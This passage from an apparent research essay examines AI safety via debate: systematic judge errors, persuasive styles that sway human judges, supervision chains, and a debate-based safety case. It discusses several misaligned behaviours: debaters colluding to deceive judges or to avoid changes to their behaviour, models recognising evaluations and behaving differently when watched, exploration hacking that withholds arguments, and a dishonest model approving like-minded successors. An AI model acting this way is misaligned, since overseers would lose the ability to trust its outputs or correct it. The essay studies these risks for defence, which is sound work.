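The theorem behind debate also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training. Systematic mistakes, where the judge gets the same kind of question wrong every time, would remain, and they are dangerous because the debaters choose which question the judge has to answer.

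One such mistake is enough to decide the debate about counting primes up to 16. Suppose the judge is right about every number except 9, which it classifies as prime. If Alice claims there are seven primes and counts 9 among them, Bob can't lead her to any number on which the judge will rule against her. If she honestly claims six, Bob can steer the debate to 9 and win. With good players, the debate gives the wrong answer every time, even though the judge is right about 15 of the 16 numbers, or 94%.

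According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win when a debate keeps splitting a question into smaller ones. The paper argues that the important measure is a judge's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach, not on typical ones. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments, in which the debaters defended fixed statements, measure only typical performance.

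Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a possible remedy, provided the jurors don't share blind spots. If one judge doesn't know that 9 is 3 × 3, two more who do would outvote it, but two copies of that judge would repeat its mistake. Consistent with this, Carro and colleagues found that accuracy after voting did not reliably improve when they increased panels of identical models from three judges to seven.

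In 2018, the systematic error that most worried Irving and colleagues was belief bias, people's tendency to favor what they already believe. They described a threshold of human judgment below which better debaters won't make debate work, and above which the debaters' ability is the main limit. Nobody knew whether people were above it. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the bias, which would help only if it is easier to reduce than to increase. If people couldn't overcome the bias, knowing which questions they judge badly might still be enough to avoid relying on their judgment for those questions.

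A recent experiment gives some idea of how easily style can sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement:

- logical fallacies
- needless jargon
- extra length
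- a framing that makes readers hold on to what they learned first

These four styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues tested the styles both when that side was accusing the culprit and when it was accusing an innocent suspect.

The effect would probably be smaller in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacies or complained about the jargon. But these styles came from a prompt, and a debater trained for a long time on human verdicts would presumably find more effective ones.

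### Extending the trend and supervising in steps

Engels and colleagues make the trend argument when they use fitted curves to estimate how often oversight will succeed across gaps wider than any they tested. In their debate game, they assume the debaters oppose each other, but note that more advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. If debaters began doing this only at a certain level of ability, results from weaker models would not show it.

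The zero-sum rule is supposed to prevent such cooperation, because a debater that helps its opponent lowers its own reward. Irving and colleagues add that this remains true if agents remember earlier debates, since returning the help would also lower an agent's reward. Their reasoning applies to agents whose only goal is to win the game. Two copies of a model that shared another goal, such as avoiding a change to their behaviour, could have a reason to cooperate.

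An extrapolated forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. Researchers can compare it with the results for each new generation of models, and a sudden miss would show that something had changed. This check works only on questions with known answers, and a model that recognised those questions might behave differently on the rest.

Such long extrapolations are less necessary if each model helps align the next. Burns and colleagues describe this as an old idea, in which people align a model slightly more capable than they are, and that model helps align a smarter one. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for AI development to proceed with each generation of models judging the next. If it does, the real gaps in capability would be small, and experiments with small gaps are much closer to the real situation than they look.

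The last model in the chain is only as trustworthy as every step before it. If each generation preserved 98% of what its supervisor intended and the losses compounded, only about 67% would remain after 20 generations. A dishonest model could do more damage by deliberately approving successors that shared its aims. The chain also has to begin with people, so it doesn't avoid the problems of human judgement.

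People could check samples from every generation and stop if the results got worse, which would limit the damage from gradual losses. In the 2023 experiments, though, intermediate models helped mainly in chess. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple chains won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### Players with aims outside the game

The player in the pixel game is a search procedure. It has no aims outside the game and can't know that anyone is testing it. When it fails to get a lie past the judge, it's because it found no lie that worked. A language model might also avoid lying because it has noticed that it is being tested.

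There is now evidence that models notice when they are being tested. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. After one stage of capabilities training, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. A model can also recognise a safety evaluation but misunderstand it, for example by concluding that the graders reward obedience when they are looking for a refusal.

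OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model shows signs of recognising evaluations. The safety organisation Apollo Research, which ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

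Models may also consider how training will change them. A LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, reports evidence that models sometimes choose their behaviour based on how it will affect later versions, which they occasionally describe as their future selves.

This means that a model may behave well in a debate experiment because of the game's incentives or because it is aware of being watched, and the experiment alone may not show which. None of this shows that a model has cheated in such an experiment.

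Awareness of training creates a further problem, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. A model could therefore avoid becoming a certain kind of debater by never making the arguments that such a debater would use, since training would never reward them. For instance, a critic might withhold a devastating objection to keep people from learning about it. This can't happen in the pixel game, because a fixed rule makes the search procedure try moves it has neglected.

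Researchers can try to build the missing trait into a toy problem by training a small model to hold back, then checking whether their methods detect it. Buhl and colleagues suggest studies of this kind. For debate, they also suggest freezing Alice after training and continuing to train Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. A trait that researchers put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that a model develops by itself, so passing these tests would be encouraging but not conclusive.

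### What a safety case would need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

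1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Experimental debates mainly support the claim that good play leads to correct answers. Developers can't check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every branch. Developers would need a proof that debate reaches nearly the same answers as M, and reasons to think M's answers are mostly true.

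If people's systematic errors are too large, M will be wrong as well. Buhl and colleagues propose estimating those errors through trial debates with human judges, on subjects such as mathematics where researchers know the answers. Researchers would also need to show that the model simulating the judges matches real people. Buhl and colleagues recognise that good results in mathematics may not hold for questions nobody can check.

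Four of the assumptions need more than any toy problem can provide:

- **The agent isn't holding back.** A toy problem can test a method for detecting exploration hacking, but the developers need evidence about their own agent. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.
- **The arguments are stable.** This depends on the questions people will really ask. In the diagram of the safety case, Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank.
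- **Human judgement is good enough on questions without an answer key.** Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, comes from long experience and may be hard to defend step by step.
- **Single mistakes do little harm.** This depends on where people use the system and what it can affect.

The last assumption has a precise form. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and k the delay before the developers retrain the agent. If training rewards exactly the right thing, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

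ρ · k · √T

so the average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. After 10,000 decisions, the bound on the average is a tenth of what it was after 100. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is enormous and the bound offers no comfort. The pixel game has no counterpart to ρ, because a wrong verdict there costs one image and nothing else.

The sketch also shows why systematic errors are worse than random errors at the same rate. Developers would run several debates on each finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. Its chance of passing three is 0.1% if the debates fail independently, but still 10% if it passes because every judge has the same blind spot.

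Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could currently make a strong safety argument this way. In 2025, they noted that the benefits of debate had not extended to judges with as much information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* have since reported benefits for such judges, which partly fills the experimental gap. The other three claims in the safety case are no better supported than before.

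### What successes, failures and null results justify

A successful experiment shows that a method can work under the conditions tested, which many plausible ideas don't. It also gives some reason to expect success in similar conditions. But it can't establish a maximum failure rate for a more capable system, particularly one that behaves differently when people are watching.

Failures seem more informative than successes. Burns and colleagues found that plain training on weak labels left much of the performance gap unrecovered, so they expect plain RLHF to scale poorly to superhuman models. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage strengthen this inference, because both probably made the toy problem easier than the real one.

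The elimination argument fails when the toy problem is harder than the real one in some respect. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges became more accurate after a debate, while all three small model judges became less accurate, though the drop was significant for only one. A researcher who had tested only the small models might have given up on debate.

The right response to a failure therefore depends on its cause. Under one rule in the rebuilt pixel game, players who named the same class had nothing to gain, so they had no reason to reveal useful evidence. Capable players would find the same loophole in any game with that rule, so it makes sense to drop the rule. If a failure instead comes from a quirk of the model standing in for the human, the method is worth testing again with a different judge.

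A null result shows at most that any effect is smaller than the experiment could have detected. It is easier to interpret alongside a control condition in which an effect should appear. Wang's runs with rewards for correct answers served as such a control. These rewards made the 1.5B model more accurate, so the training recipe could produce an improvement, but the judge's rewards did not. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers (2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 5.9), so we can infer little about the judge from that model's lack of progress with it.

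The rebuilt pixel game was used to compare debate and consultancy with trained judges, but without such a control, so the judge may have been unable to learn from an opponent's choices. Researchers could check this with an artificial game in which the right answer depends on what the opponent chose not to reveal. If the same judge network learned to win that game, its failure to benefit from debate about images would be much stronger evidence against debate.
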